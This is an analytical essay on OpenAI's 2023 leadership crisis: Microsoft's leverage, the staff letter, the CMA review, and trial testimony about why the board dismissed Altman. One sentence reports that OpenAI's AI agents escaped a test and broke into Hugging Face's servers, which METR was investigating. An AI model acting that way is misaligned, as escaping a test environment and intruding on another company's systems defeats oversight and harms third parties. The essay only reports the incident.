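Microsoft's money had already influenced OpenAI before the leadership crisis. Murati testified that Altman had told her a $100 million revenue target for 2022 was important for securing Microsoft's next investment.

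Microsoft also had a license to OpenAI's technology. During the crisis, Nadella said on the podcast On with Kara Swisher (2023), "We have all the IP rights and all the capability." He added that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft could continue the work alone. He was reassuring customers, but OpenAI's directors could also hear the interview. A news article archived by News Sniffer reported that Microsoft already had copies of OpenAI's most advanced technology and could rebuild the company internally without losing much time or money. OpenAI's researchers could therefore have continued their work at Microsoft with models they knew.

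Microsoft's license did not cover artificial general intelligence, so OpenAI's directors could have cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that the company had built such a system. They would have struggled to justify that declaration in 2023.

Microsoft did use its ability to hire. On the morning of Saturday 18 November, Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea." That evening he sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, about a new subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc. Its papers were ready to file as soon as the state office in Washington opened on Monday. Microsoft calculated that it would cost about $25 billion to hire OpenAI's staff and match their pay and the equity OpenAI had promised them. Late on Sunday, after the board had appointed Emmett Shear, Nadella announced the plan. On Tuesday morning Scott confirmed that Microsoft would hire anyone from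 OpenAI who wanted to come.

Employees began threatening to resign before Microsoft offered them anything. Scott wrote to colleagues that weekend about a "whole horde" who had promised Altman and Brockman they would leave. But the offer gave them somewhere to go together, with the same pay and much of the same technology.

Helen Toner, one of the directors, said at the trial that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). She said it had "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" and given Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Toner had a reason to blame outside pressure for the board's defeat, but she was also one of the few people who knew what had changed the directors' minds.

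Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). He said he had wanted to stabilize OpenAI and had made backup plans in case people left. *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*, from Courthouse News, reported that he was afraid of losing them to Google, Musk's company xAI or a new start-up. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he told the jury. His account is compatible with Toner's, because an offer made to keep researchers away from Google would have put just as much pressure on OpenAI's board.

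### Choosing the new directors

Microsoft was more directly involved in discussions about who should replace the old board. On Tuesday 21 November, Altman exchanged messages with Nadella, Scott and Smith about possible directors. The first public version of the messages hid the names of rejected candidates, but lawyers introduced a fuller version during Nadella's testimony. GeekWire reported that Scott's "strong strong no" referred to Diane Greene, the former head of Google Cloud. Nadella also objected to Bing Gordon, who had spent 14 years on Amazon's board. Nadella acknowledged in court that he had opposed both candidates because of their ties to companies that competed with Microsoft in AI.

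Microsoft had less success getting the people it wanted onto the board. It suggested 13 or 14 candidates, according to The American Bazaar, and none joined at first. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had proposed, became a director in March 2024. Smith called Larry Summers "mercurial" and too risky, since Summers would help decide Altman's future. Altman replied that he would accept Summers to save the company and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked for Summers's phone number, and Summers joined the board.

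GeekWire described Microsoft's role as close to a "shadow veto." That description fits Greene and Gordon better than Summers, although the messages don't establish that either of them would have joined the board if Microsoft had liked them. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board could have ignored Nadella's suggestions. The board was legally free to do so, because the outgoing directors appointed their successors. But Altman, whom the board had just dismissed, was asking OpenAI's largest investor which people it would accept as his new supervisors.

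Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the people he had suggested for OpenAI's board had a background in AI safety. Nadella replied that he had not thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors mature enough to make sure OpenAI "doesn't blow up." That was a sensible answer for a company protecting $13 billion, but a charity's board also needed people who could judge whether OpenAI was serving its purpose.

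When Altman testified the next day, Musk's lawyer pressed him on his conditions for returning, which included the old board's departure and Nadella's approval of the new one. Altman said he could have had a "much easier life" at Microsoft but came back because he cared about the mission and the people. The jury also saw a clip from a 2024 podcast in which Altman said the board had "the legal ability to fire me" but "in practice it didn't quite work," which he called a governance failure (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*).

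### Uber's investors and OpenAI's supplier

Uber's investors had most of the formal powers that Microsoft lacked.

| | Uber's investors, 2017 | Microsoft, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | About 40%, among the five that asked Kalanick to resign | None on OpenAI's directors or chief executive |
| Board seats | Benchmark chose one director | None |
| Use of the courts | Benchmark sued Kalanick | None during the crisis |
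| Control of daily operations | None | Supplied all of OpenAI's computing power |
| Jobs for staff who left | None offered | A new research lab, open to everyone |
| Result | The founder resigned | The founder returned |

Investors can sometimes force a founder out quickly. Kalanick resigned on the evening he received the investors' letter, but five firms had to agree on the letter first, and Benchmark needed another seven months to settle the dispute over his remaining power. To use their formal powers, investors have to win a vote or persuade a judge, while Microsoft could set up a subsidiary and offer people jobs on its own authority. Microsoft never had to remove an OpenAI director, because it could make the directors' decision much more damaging to OpenAI.

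But a supplier that invests in its customer also has a lot to lose. Nadella testified that Microsoft had taken a "massive dependency on OpenAI" by outsourcing much of its most important AI development, according to GeekWire. Microsoft couldn't afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and another for its own researchers, so its own teams didn't get one. In April 2022, he wrote to colleagues that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft for its personal computers' software, and Microsoft went on to become the more powerful company.

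This dependence probably explains why Microsoft offered jobs and didn't threaten to switch off the servers. A January 2023 memo to its board projected a return of $92 billion on the OpenAI investment. Shutting down ChatGPT would have destroyed much of that value and angered the researchers whose work Microsoft needed. Hiring them would have been expensive, but Microsoft would have kept the people and could still have used the technology. The offer was therefore more credible than a threat to cut off computing. A venture firm is less exposed because it can lose its whole stake in a start-up without having to rebuild its own products.

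The crisis made Microsoft want to rely on OpenAI less. Microsoft reconsidered its investment strategy afterwards, according to a New York Times report cited by The Decoder. In March 2024 it bought some assets from Inflection AI, another model developer, and hired some of its staff.

### Did Microsoft control OpenAI?

The CMA opened an investigation on 8 December 2023 because of Altman's dismissal and return. British merger law distinguishes material influence, the ability to affect a company's policy, from de facto control, the ability to decide it. Regulators can review a move from one to the other. Microsoft accepted that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but the CMA could no longer review that step. It therefore had to decide whether Microsoft had since acquired control.

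OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither. In September 2024 it changed its account, describing Microsoft's position in relation to five inputs critical to OpenAI's business and giving examples of how Microsoft had used such leverage. The published decision omits most of the details for confidentiality reasons. The two companies were renegotiating their terms around that time, which gave OpenAI a reason to complain.

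On 5 March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" but not control, which left it without the power to review the partnership. On Altman's return, it described Microsoft as "an influential actor, rather than a driver." It gave several reasons:

- The board's decision to dismiss Altman had nothing to do with Microsoft, and the directors had not consulted it.
- Microsoft dealt mainly with Altman and other OpenAI executives during the crisis.
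- Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support, but OpenAI's staff and executives organized the petition and also put pressure on the board.
- Altman consulted Microsoft about the new directors, but its opinion did not decide the matter.

The messages made public in 2026 are consistent with the last point, since Summers joined despite Smith's doubts. The CMA's account also supports a moderate version of the leverage view. Microsoft's help may have been necessary for Altman's return, but nothing suggests it would have been enough if the staff had been content to work for Shear.

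The decision covered only the partnership "in its current form," and the CMA relied particularly on recent changes that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for computing. In January 2025, more than a year into the investigation, Microsoft had given up part of its exclusive right to supply OpenAI. The CMA did not rule on whether Microsoft had controlled the company at the end of 2023. It also examined OpenAI's commercial policy as a whole and found examples both for and against Microsoft's control. In early 2023 OpenAI discussed a joint project with a company that competed with a Microsoft product, but the project did not go ahead. OpenAI later went ahead with a deal to put ChatGPT on Apple's devices.

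### How long the leverage lasts

Microsoft had less power over OpenAI at first. In 2016 OpenAI ran its research on Amazon's cloud under a deal that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million. It moved to Microsoft that year after Altman negotiated a better offer. When Microsoft balked at the cost of a large project in 2017, OpenAI took it to Google. Scott complained in early 2018 that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs," meaning interchangeable chips. Microsoft gained leverage later, when OpenAI's models needed far more computing and OpenAI's contracts ruled out other suppliers.

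Since then, OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 and an amended agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced in April 2026 have removed most of the contracts' exclusive terms.

| | November 2023 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud capacity | Microsoft was the only supplier | OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft lost its right of first refusal on new capacity | Microsoft is the "primary" partner, but OpenAI can serve customers through any cloud |
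| License to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive, but not for artificial general intelligence | Runs through 2032, whatever OpenAI achieves | Runs through 2032, but is no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's financial return | Capped | About 27% of the shares, with no cap | Same shareholding, with a cap on the revenue OpenAI pays over |

Microsoft gave up its exclusive position but received a lot in return for its consent. The restructuring was a "Major Decision" that required Microsoft's approval, and a large investment led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing it by the end of 2025. Microsoft's formal veto therefore gave it leverage that did not depend on its data centers. The veto was useful over months of negotiation, although it had not helped Microsoft during the five days of November 2023.

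Six days after the restructuring closed, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with AWS. It was also building data centers with Oracle and SoftBank through a venture called Stargate. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) notes that OpenAI also had a deal with Google Cloud by April 2026. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote that three years earlier "we relied on a single compute provider," and that having several now gave the company resilience.

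A threat to cut off computing would therefore be weaker today, though still serious. The Azure commitment is more than six times as large as the AWS contract, and moving that much work would take time. The commitment also makes Microsoft more dependent on OpenAI. It is about 12 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue of a little over $20 billion, so Microsoft will be paid in full only if OpenAI keeps growing. If a leadership crisis stopped that growth, Microsoft would have even more reason to intervene than it did in 2023, and so would OpenAI's other suppliers.

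Microsoft put pressure on OpenAI's board by offering jobs to the company's employees, and that offer never depended on an exclusive contract. Other rich technology companies could make the same offer, though the main obstacle now is the price. Investors valued OpenAI at $86 billion in the sale they were planning in November 2023, and at $852 billion by the time of the trial. If the cost of matching employees' equity has risen in proportion, an offer like Microsoft's would cost about ten times as much. Few companies could pay that, and their own shareholders might object.

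Google and Amazon now hold the position with Anthropic that Microsoft once held with OpenAI. Both have invested in Anthropic and supply it with cloud capacity, partly to increase their own cloud sales, as The Decoder noted. The CMA reviewed both relationships after it opened the OpenAI case, according to the law firm Weil. Having two suppliers makes Anthropic less exposed to a threat from either. If one tried to influence the choice of chief executive by restricting computing power, the other would have a commercial reason to provide more.

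But this protection depends on the two suppliers wanting different things. If Anthropic's board dismissed a chief executive whom both suppliers trusted, the suppliers might press for the same outcome, and each could offer jobs to the staff. Google also develops its own models, so it might gain from hiring Anthropic's researchers even if its investment lost value.

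## What staff can threaten when their skills are scarce

Microsoft's job offer put pressure on OpenAI's board only because the staff seemed ready to accept it. They said so in an open letter to the directors on Monday 20 November 2023, and almost the whole company had signed by that night.

### The letter

The signatories wrote that the directors "do not have the competence to oversee OpenAI." They accused the board of offering no evidence against Altman, negotiating in bad faith and being willing to destroy the company. They threatened to leave for Microsoft "imminently" unless every director resigned, according to Fortune (2023). They also wanted Altman and Brockman back and two new lead independent directors, suggesting Bret Taylor and Will Hurd, a former congressman who had left the board earlier that year.

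Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported that around 500 people signed at first and more than 700 had signed by Monday afternoon. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the total at 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, by the end of the day. Other counts are slightly lower, but the lowest, 738, still means that only 32 employees did not sign.

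Ilya Sutskever signed the letter, although he was a director himself and it called on the whole board to resign. He had badly misjudged how his colleagues would react to the dismissal. He later testified that he hadn't thought they would cheer it, but "I had not expected them to feel strongly either way," Calcalist reported. Mira Murati was the first to sign, according to 凤凰网, which drew on the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*.

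Murati had taken part in an earlier ultimatum. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that at one meeting, she and other executives told the directors that the executive team would quit unless the directors explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes. The directors didn't resign, and Murati was still at the company on Monday. The board also held out against the letter for another day. When it gave way, the staff got most of what they had asked for, although Adam D'Angelo kept his seat and Hurd did not come back.

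### Why the directors had to take it seriously

A threat to resign is usually weak because the employee has more to lose than the company does. An employee who quits loses a salary and can't be sure that others will follow. Microsoft's promise to hire all of OpenAI's staff removed much of that risk. California also does not enforce most non-compete agreements, so the staff could have started work for a competitor almost immediately.

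OpenAI, on the other hand, had a great deal to lose. Investors were about to value it at $86 billion, or about $112 million for each of its 770 employees. Uber in 2017 was worth about $68 billion and had roughly 14,000 employees, or just under $5 million each. The comparison is crude because much of OpenAI's value lay in models that would still exist if everyone left. But very few people had trained models on that scale. The board could not have replaced hundreds of them within months, and OpenAI's competitors would have kept improving their models in the meantime.

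The $86 billion figure came from a pending tender offer for employees' shares, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital. Investors had valued OpenAI at about $29 billion earlier in 2023, so a stake worth $1 million then would have been worth nearly $3 million at the new price, ignoring dilution from new shares. Altman's removal put the sale in doubt, and because OpenAI was not publicly traded, employees had few other chances to sell their shares.

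The tender offer gave employees a strong reason to want Altman back, but it also meant they had more money to lose by leaving, because those who went to Microsoft might have had to give up their OpenAI shares. Microsoft privately estimated that hiring everyone would cost $25 billion, or about $32 million per person. It didn't publicly promise to match their pay until Tuesday, so most of the signatories had threatened to leave before they could be sure how much they would lose by doing so.

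### Why they signed

Money doesn't explain everyone's behavior, though it is the explanation outsiders give most often and the timing of the tender offer supports it. Sutskever, who held one of the largest stakes, testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity that weekend. Recent hires presumably had much less to gain from the sale than veterans did, but most of them must have signed too, since 97% of the company did.

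The best evidence of loyalty comes from people who acted before Microsoft had offered them anything. Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, resigned within hours of Altman's dismissal, as did the researchers Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor. Dozens more announced their resignations on Sunday night, when the board chose Emmett Shear as chief executive. The people who resigned were still a small part of the staff, and it isn't clear that they were loyal mainly to Altman. That Monday, many employees posted a sentence online that didn't mention him, "OpenAI is nothing without its people," which Engadget quoted.

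Some signatories may have believed they were protecting the mission. They complained in the letter that the directors lacked "care for our mission and employees." Sutskever's testimony supports this explanation in his own case. He recalled that Helen Toner told executives the company's destruction would be consistent with its mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think those of November 2023 qualified.

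However, OpenAI's employees did not agree on what the mission required. Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues report in *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI ‘Safety’* that, before the dismissal, employees had argued about whether the company was developing AI safely enough. People on both sides must have signed the letter. Perhaps they at least agreed that the company's collapse would help nobody. The board had also given employees who worried about safety little reason to take its side, because it would not explain what Altman had done.

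There is some direct evidence of pressure from colleagues. An employee told Business Insider that senior staff with a lot of equity had phoned others late on Sunday to urge them to sign, and that nobody really wanted to work at Microsoft. Toner later said that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. The first account is anonymous and the second comes from a director on the losing side, so neither is strong evidence of how common such pressure was.

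Even so, later signers were probably under some pressure. Once 500 people had signed, anyone who did not could expect to work either in a nearly empty office or under a chief executive who knew they had not supported him. Signing was therefore the safer choice, whatever a person thought of Altman. The near-unanimous total made the letter famous, but the last 250 signatures are weaker evidence of conviction than the first 500.

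### Murati's part in the return

Mira Murati was the board's choice to run the company, but she became one of the main people working to bring Altman back. She gave her clearest explanation at a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco in June 2026. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) reported her remarks. She said she had realized that the directors' decision could be catastrophic for the company and felt she had to act quickly, and that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't. The situation looked chaotic from outside, she said, but she knew throughout that her job was to provide stability and get the team working again.

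Helen Toner remembered Murati as much less decisive. In a deposition, she said Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind." According to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, Toner also said that Murati was not interested in telling her team how her conversations with directors had contributed to Altman's removal. Murati had complained to the directors that Altman told different people opposite things. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported that she repeated this concern at the 2026 trial. She had also supplied most of the screenshots in a memo that Sutskever wrote for the outside directors.

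Text messages from the trial show that Murati kept Altman informed during the crisis. She warned him that things looked "directionally very bad" for his chances and called Shear, the board's new choice, a "rando Twitch guy."

Murati's and Toner's accounts can be reconciled. Murati described what would have happened if Altman had stayed away, and Toner described why. The staff had heard no convincing reason for the dismissal from anyone they trusted. Murati knew many of the reasons and had the staff's trust, so she might have persuaded some of them to stay. Instead, she signed the letter first, which made the collapse she feared more likely. Both women also have reputations to protect. Murati's account makes her the person who saved the company, while Toner's shifts some of the blame for the board's defeat onto Murati.

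Even if Murati had defended the decision, hundreds of people might still have left. But this episode supports the execution view, because the directors appointed her interim chief executive without making sure she would publicly defend the decision she had helped bring about. A more careful board could have confirmed her support before it voted, or chosen somebody else.

### Uber's petition and the five who left Apple

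After Travis Kalanick resigned in June 2017, more than 1,000 of Uber's about 14,000 employees (around 7%) signed a petition asking the board to bring him back in an operating role. They admitted that he had flaws. The board did not take him back.

The Uber signatories did not threaten to resign, and no competitor had offered to hire them all. Uber's drivers, whom it did not count as employees, could keep working whatever happened at headquarters. Many of the complaints that had brought Kalanick down also came from staff. Uber's main investors wanted him gone, whereas OpenAI's wanted Altman back, so even many more signatures might not have been enough.

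Only five employees followed Steve Jobs out of Apple in September 1985: Rich Page, Bud Tribble, George Crow, Susan Barnes and Dan'l Lewin. Together they could design a computer, write its software, manage the money and sell to universities, which was most of what Jobs needed to start NeXT. They did not try to get him his old job back.

Apple sued Jobs and Page within days, accusing Jobs of planning a competing business while he was still chairman and of using confidential information. Jobs joked that a company with more than 4,300 people should be able to compete with six people in blue jeans. By his figure, the five who left with him made up about 0.1% of the workforce. Apple dropped the case early in 1986 without receiving damages, after NeXT accepted limits on its first product.

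The lawsuit suggests that Apple took the loss of a few skilled people seriously. OpenAI would have had more trouble bringing a similar suit in 2023, because Microsoft already had a license to most of the technology that departing researchers might have taken with them.

| Group | People | Workforce | Share | What they did | Did the founder return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, 1985 | 5 | About 4,300 | 0.1% | Left with Jobs | Not for more than a decade |
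| Uber, 2017 | More than 1,000 | About 14,000 | 7% | Asked for Kalanick's return | No |
| OpenAI, 2023 | 747 | 770 | 97% | Threatened to leave for Microsoft | Yes, within five days |
| Nvidia, 2026 | About 7,500, unverified | At least 36,000 | About a fifth at most | Asked for Huang's return | Yes, after eleven days |

Nvidia's petition only partly fits this pattern, because Jensen Huang came back with a much smaller share of the staff behind him, and they had not threatened to leave. Investors and the White House were also pressing for his return. A united workforce may be enough to defeat a board, but a founder with other powerful supporters can return without one.

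### Scarce skills or valuable shares?

OpenAI's employees had rare skills, which made it dangerous for the board to lose them. They also had a large financial stake, which is a separate cause because it gave them a reason to prefer one chief executive over another. If their skills mattered most, employees like these should also be able to win disputes that have nothing to do with money, but if their shares mattered most, they should unite only when a decision threatens the value of their equity.

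Uber looks like a useful comparison because many of its employees also held shares they could not easily sell, but most were easier to replace than OpenAI's researchers. The failure of their petition is only weak evidence that skills were decisive, because they never threatened to leave and some probably thought their shares would be safer without Kalanick. Apple's share price rose when Jobs resigned, so its employees had little financial reason to protest either.

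A better test would be a research institute whose staff have rare skills but no shares. If its board dismissed a popular director and then reversed itself because the researchers threatened to leave, equity could not be the explanation. Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, would be a slightly weaker test. Its researchers receive stock, but the stock's price depends on a huge advertising business and might hardly move if the laboratory lost its leader. The opposite case would be a company whose employees own a lot of stock but have common skills. If they all threatened to leave and the board hired other people instead, a financial stake would not be enough to make a board reverse its decision.

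OpenAI could also use its own records to check how far money explains who signed the letter and when. Employees who had recently joined, or had already sold most of their shares, had less to lose if the tender offer collapsed. If they signed as early as the people with the most to lose, money would explain less than critics of the letter have assumed. If the wealthiest employees signed first and the others followed overnight, that would fit Business Insider's account.

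### Whether the leverage lasts

Competition for AI researchers intensified further after 2023. In June 2025, Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed how common such offers were, but hired several OpenAI researchers that summer. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta also offered Andrew Tulloch, who had founded Thinking Machines Lab with Murati after she left OpenAI, a package that could have been worth $1.5 billion over six years. Meta called that description inaccurate. Tulloch turned the offer down but joined Meta a few months later.

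Offers like these give a few individuals enormous bargaining power, but they may make it harder for a whole staff to act together. In 2023 Microsoft offered to hire all of OpenAI's staff, so a junior employee could threaten to leave as safely as a famous researcher. Meta wanted only a few dozen people. A researcher with an offer that large can bargain without a petition, but colleagues who have no offer can't safely threaten to leave too.

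OpenAI's staff has also grown to about 4,500. For 97% of them to threaten to leave, about 4,400 people would have to sign, and some company would need room to hire them. Many don't know Altman personally. Employees have had chances to sell shares, including a $6.6 billion sale in October 2025. Those who sold a lot can better afford to resign, but they have less reason to worry about the next sale.

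Employees of AI companies still organize. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately controlling the speed of automated AI development. Of the signatories, 394 worked at OpenAI, roughly 9% of its staff, including Pachocki, by then its chief scientist. The signatories asked for something that might one day reduce the value of their shares, which is weak evidence against the idea that these employees unite only over money. But they addressed the request to a government and did not threaten to stop work if it refused.

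In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had violated policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit investigating how OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test and broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. He said OpenAI had objected to the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

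Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a longer account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They denied leaking information to the press and said they had acted within the company's norms as they understood them. Wang had accidentally opened a sensitive email in an executive's inbox, which she could still access although she had already asked IT to remove her access. She said she had reported it within minutes. The three warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak openly. They asked OpenAI to keep its promises to outside safety auditors, but did not ask for their jobs back.

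All three had unusual expertise, but OpenAI decided it could do without them. Rare skills therefore don't protect an employee who can't stop the company's work. The case is only a rough test of the two explanations, because nobody's shares depended on whether these researchers stayed and they had no mass threat behind them. They ended their letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people," which their colleagues had posted three years earlier, in 2023, alongside a threat from nearly the entire staff. The three researchers had already lost their jobs when they repeated it.

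Automation could further change how much leverage staff have. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), which drew on a securities filing. The daily amount of code per engineer was over 45 times its 2024 level. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI's Greg Brockman testified in the spring that AI was writing 70% to 80% of the company's code, Big Technology reported.

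These figures don't mean that a board could already ignore a walkout. People still led about three-quarters of Anthropic's research work in August, and engineers who write little code still decide what to build and check the results. For now, automation may even give more power to the few people who direct the models, since each is responsible for far more output than before.

But if the models' share of the work keeps growing this quickly, a board will need fewer people to keep a company running through a crisis. The models can't resign, and employees who leave lose access to them. In November 2023, only 23 of OpenAI's employees had not signed the letter by the end of Monday, far too few to run the company. The same share, 3%, would be about 135 people today. Before making a threat, OpenAI's next board, or its next group of angry employees, would have to consider whether 135 people and the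 company's models could keep it going for a few months.

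## The reasons boards gave: mission, candor, conduct and results

OpenAI's employees complained in their November 2023 letter that the directors had given them no evidence against Sam Altman. Outsiders had none either, and many guessed that the dismissal was about the mission. According to MacLellan, a leading theory at the time was that the directors feared Altman was turning research into products before proper safeguards existed. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* presented the affair as the collapse of a "nonprofit firewall" under the power of money. The directors' explanation was narrower, and most of the evidence since supports it.

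### What the board told the public and the staff

In its 17 November announcement, OpenAI said the board had concluded after a "deliberative review process" that Altman "was not consistently candid" with it, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities." OpenAI described advancing the mission as the most important of those responsibilities. The directors argued that they couldn't oversee the mission if the chief executive kept things from them. They didn't accuse Altman of betraying the mission or of building anything unsafe.

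In a message to staff that weekend, quoted by MacLellan, the company said the firing had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or with its "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices." It attributed the firing to a "breakdown in communications" between Altman and the board. That may have reassured people who feared fraud or a dangerous discovery, but it also made the dismissal look like an overreaction, since few employees would want to put their company at risk over poor communication.

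### The WilmerHale review

The new board asked Bret Taylor and Larry Summers to oversee a review of the affair, and in December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people, examined more than 30,000 documents, and finished in March 2024. OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the full report (OODA Loop, 2024).

According to the summary OpenAI released, WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement had accurately given its reasons for removing Altman. The board had lost trust in him, and its decision did not come from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors and customers. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion," but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal."

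That last phrase is a weak defense of Altman, because a chief executive's conduct rarely obliges a board to dismiss him. It leaves open whether dismissing Altman was reasonable. The summary contains no finding on whether he lied to the directors.

WilmerHale was more critical of how the board had reached its decision. It found that the directors had moved quickly and had not warned important partners, made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to answer. These findings are hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" described in the directors' announcement.

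Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back, and a finding of serious dishonesty would have forced them to consider removing him again, which is a reason for caution about the conclusions that favor him. The finding that the firing was not about AI safety is more secure, because Helen Toner, who lost her seat over the affair and had no reason to protect Altman, had also said so.

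### What the directors and Murati said under oath

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made much more of the evidence public in 2026. Toner said in video testimony that the directors had discussed among themselves "a pattern of behavior," with "no one single cause," Newsday (2026) reported. It concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She also mentioned complaints from two members of his management team and "his manipulation of board processes," according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. Tasha McCauley gave a similar list and recalled "repeated crisis events." She said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, Piedmont Exedra reported.

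Several incidents made up the pattern.

**The release of ChatGPT.** Toner said that Altman did not tell the board before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes her as saying, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." In her deposition, she said she first heard of it when an employee asked another director whether the board knew. The versions differ slightly, but in neither did she hear the news from Altman. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication, according to Khaleej Times. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness, but her account fits Toner's.

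OpenAI had an internal board that reviewed new models for safety before release. Mira Murati testified that Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared one model to skip this review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether she thought he was telling the truth. Ilya Sutskever had described what appears to be the same episode, involving GPT-4 Turbo, in his memo to the outside directors.

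**Toner's seat.** In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's. Sutskever called publishing it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point he also supported asking her to leave. Toner's complaint about Altman was that, after it came out, he lied to other directors to get her off the board, which would have directly affected the board's ability to supervise him.

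**Relations among executives.** Sutskever's 52-page memo began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. In his October 2025 deposition, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. He also faulted Altman for what sounds more like indecision than dishonesty, neither accepting nor rejecting demands by Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, to run all of OpenAI's research and have Greg Brockman fired.

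Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email, and only to the three outside directors. He feared that if Altman learned of their discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

The memo relied heavily on Murati and was less well researched than its length suggests. Sutskever had written that Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behavior, but his source was Murati's account of a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. He never asked Lightcap about it. He also had not spoken about the safety review to Jason Kwon, the colleague whose opinion Altman had supposedly misrepresented, and he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. He said "It didn't occur to me" when OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not checked with the people he named.

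Sutskever did not withdraw his accusations. He said he had learned how important firsthand knowledge was, but no facts that changed his mind. He still owned a stake in OpenAI and believed the company was probably paying his legal fees, so testimony that damaged its chief executive was against his financial interest. That makes it more credible.

Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati all described Altman as less than honest, but their accounts were not independent. Sutskever got much of his material from Murati, and the outside directors got much of theirs from Sutskever. The ChatGPT launch and the attempt to remove Toner are better evidence of what the directors knew firsthand.

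Some of the testimony fits the theory that the board dismissed Altman to protect the mission. McCauley worried that the nonprofit's oversight was weakening just as "the stakes were going to get a lot higher." Sutskever recalled that over the weekend after the dismissal, the directors and Anthropic's leaders discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. He opposed the idea and thought Toner was its strongest supporter. The talks soon ended because of practical obstacles. They are weak evidence of why the directors had dismissed Altman. Considering a competitor known for its focus on safety suggests that the directors cared about more than honesty, but by then they also urgently needed someone to run OpenAI.

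The timing of the dismissal also has an ordinary explanation that does not depend on an alarming technical discovery. Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year and was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. Departures from the board in 2023 gave him that chance.

### Altman's answers, and how the lawsuit ended

On 12 May 2026, Altman told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Under cross-examination by Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, he admitted that he had not always been truthful in his life, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). He acknowledged having heard people call him a liar.

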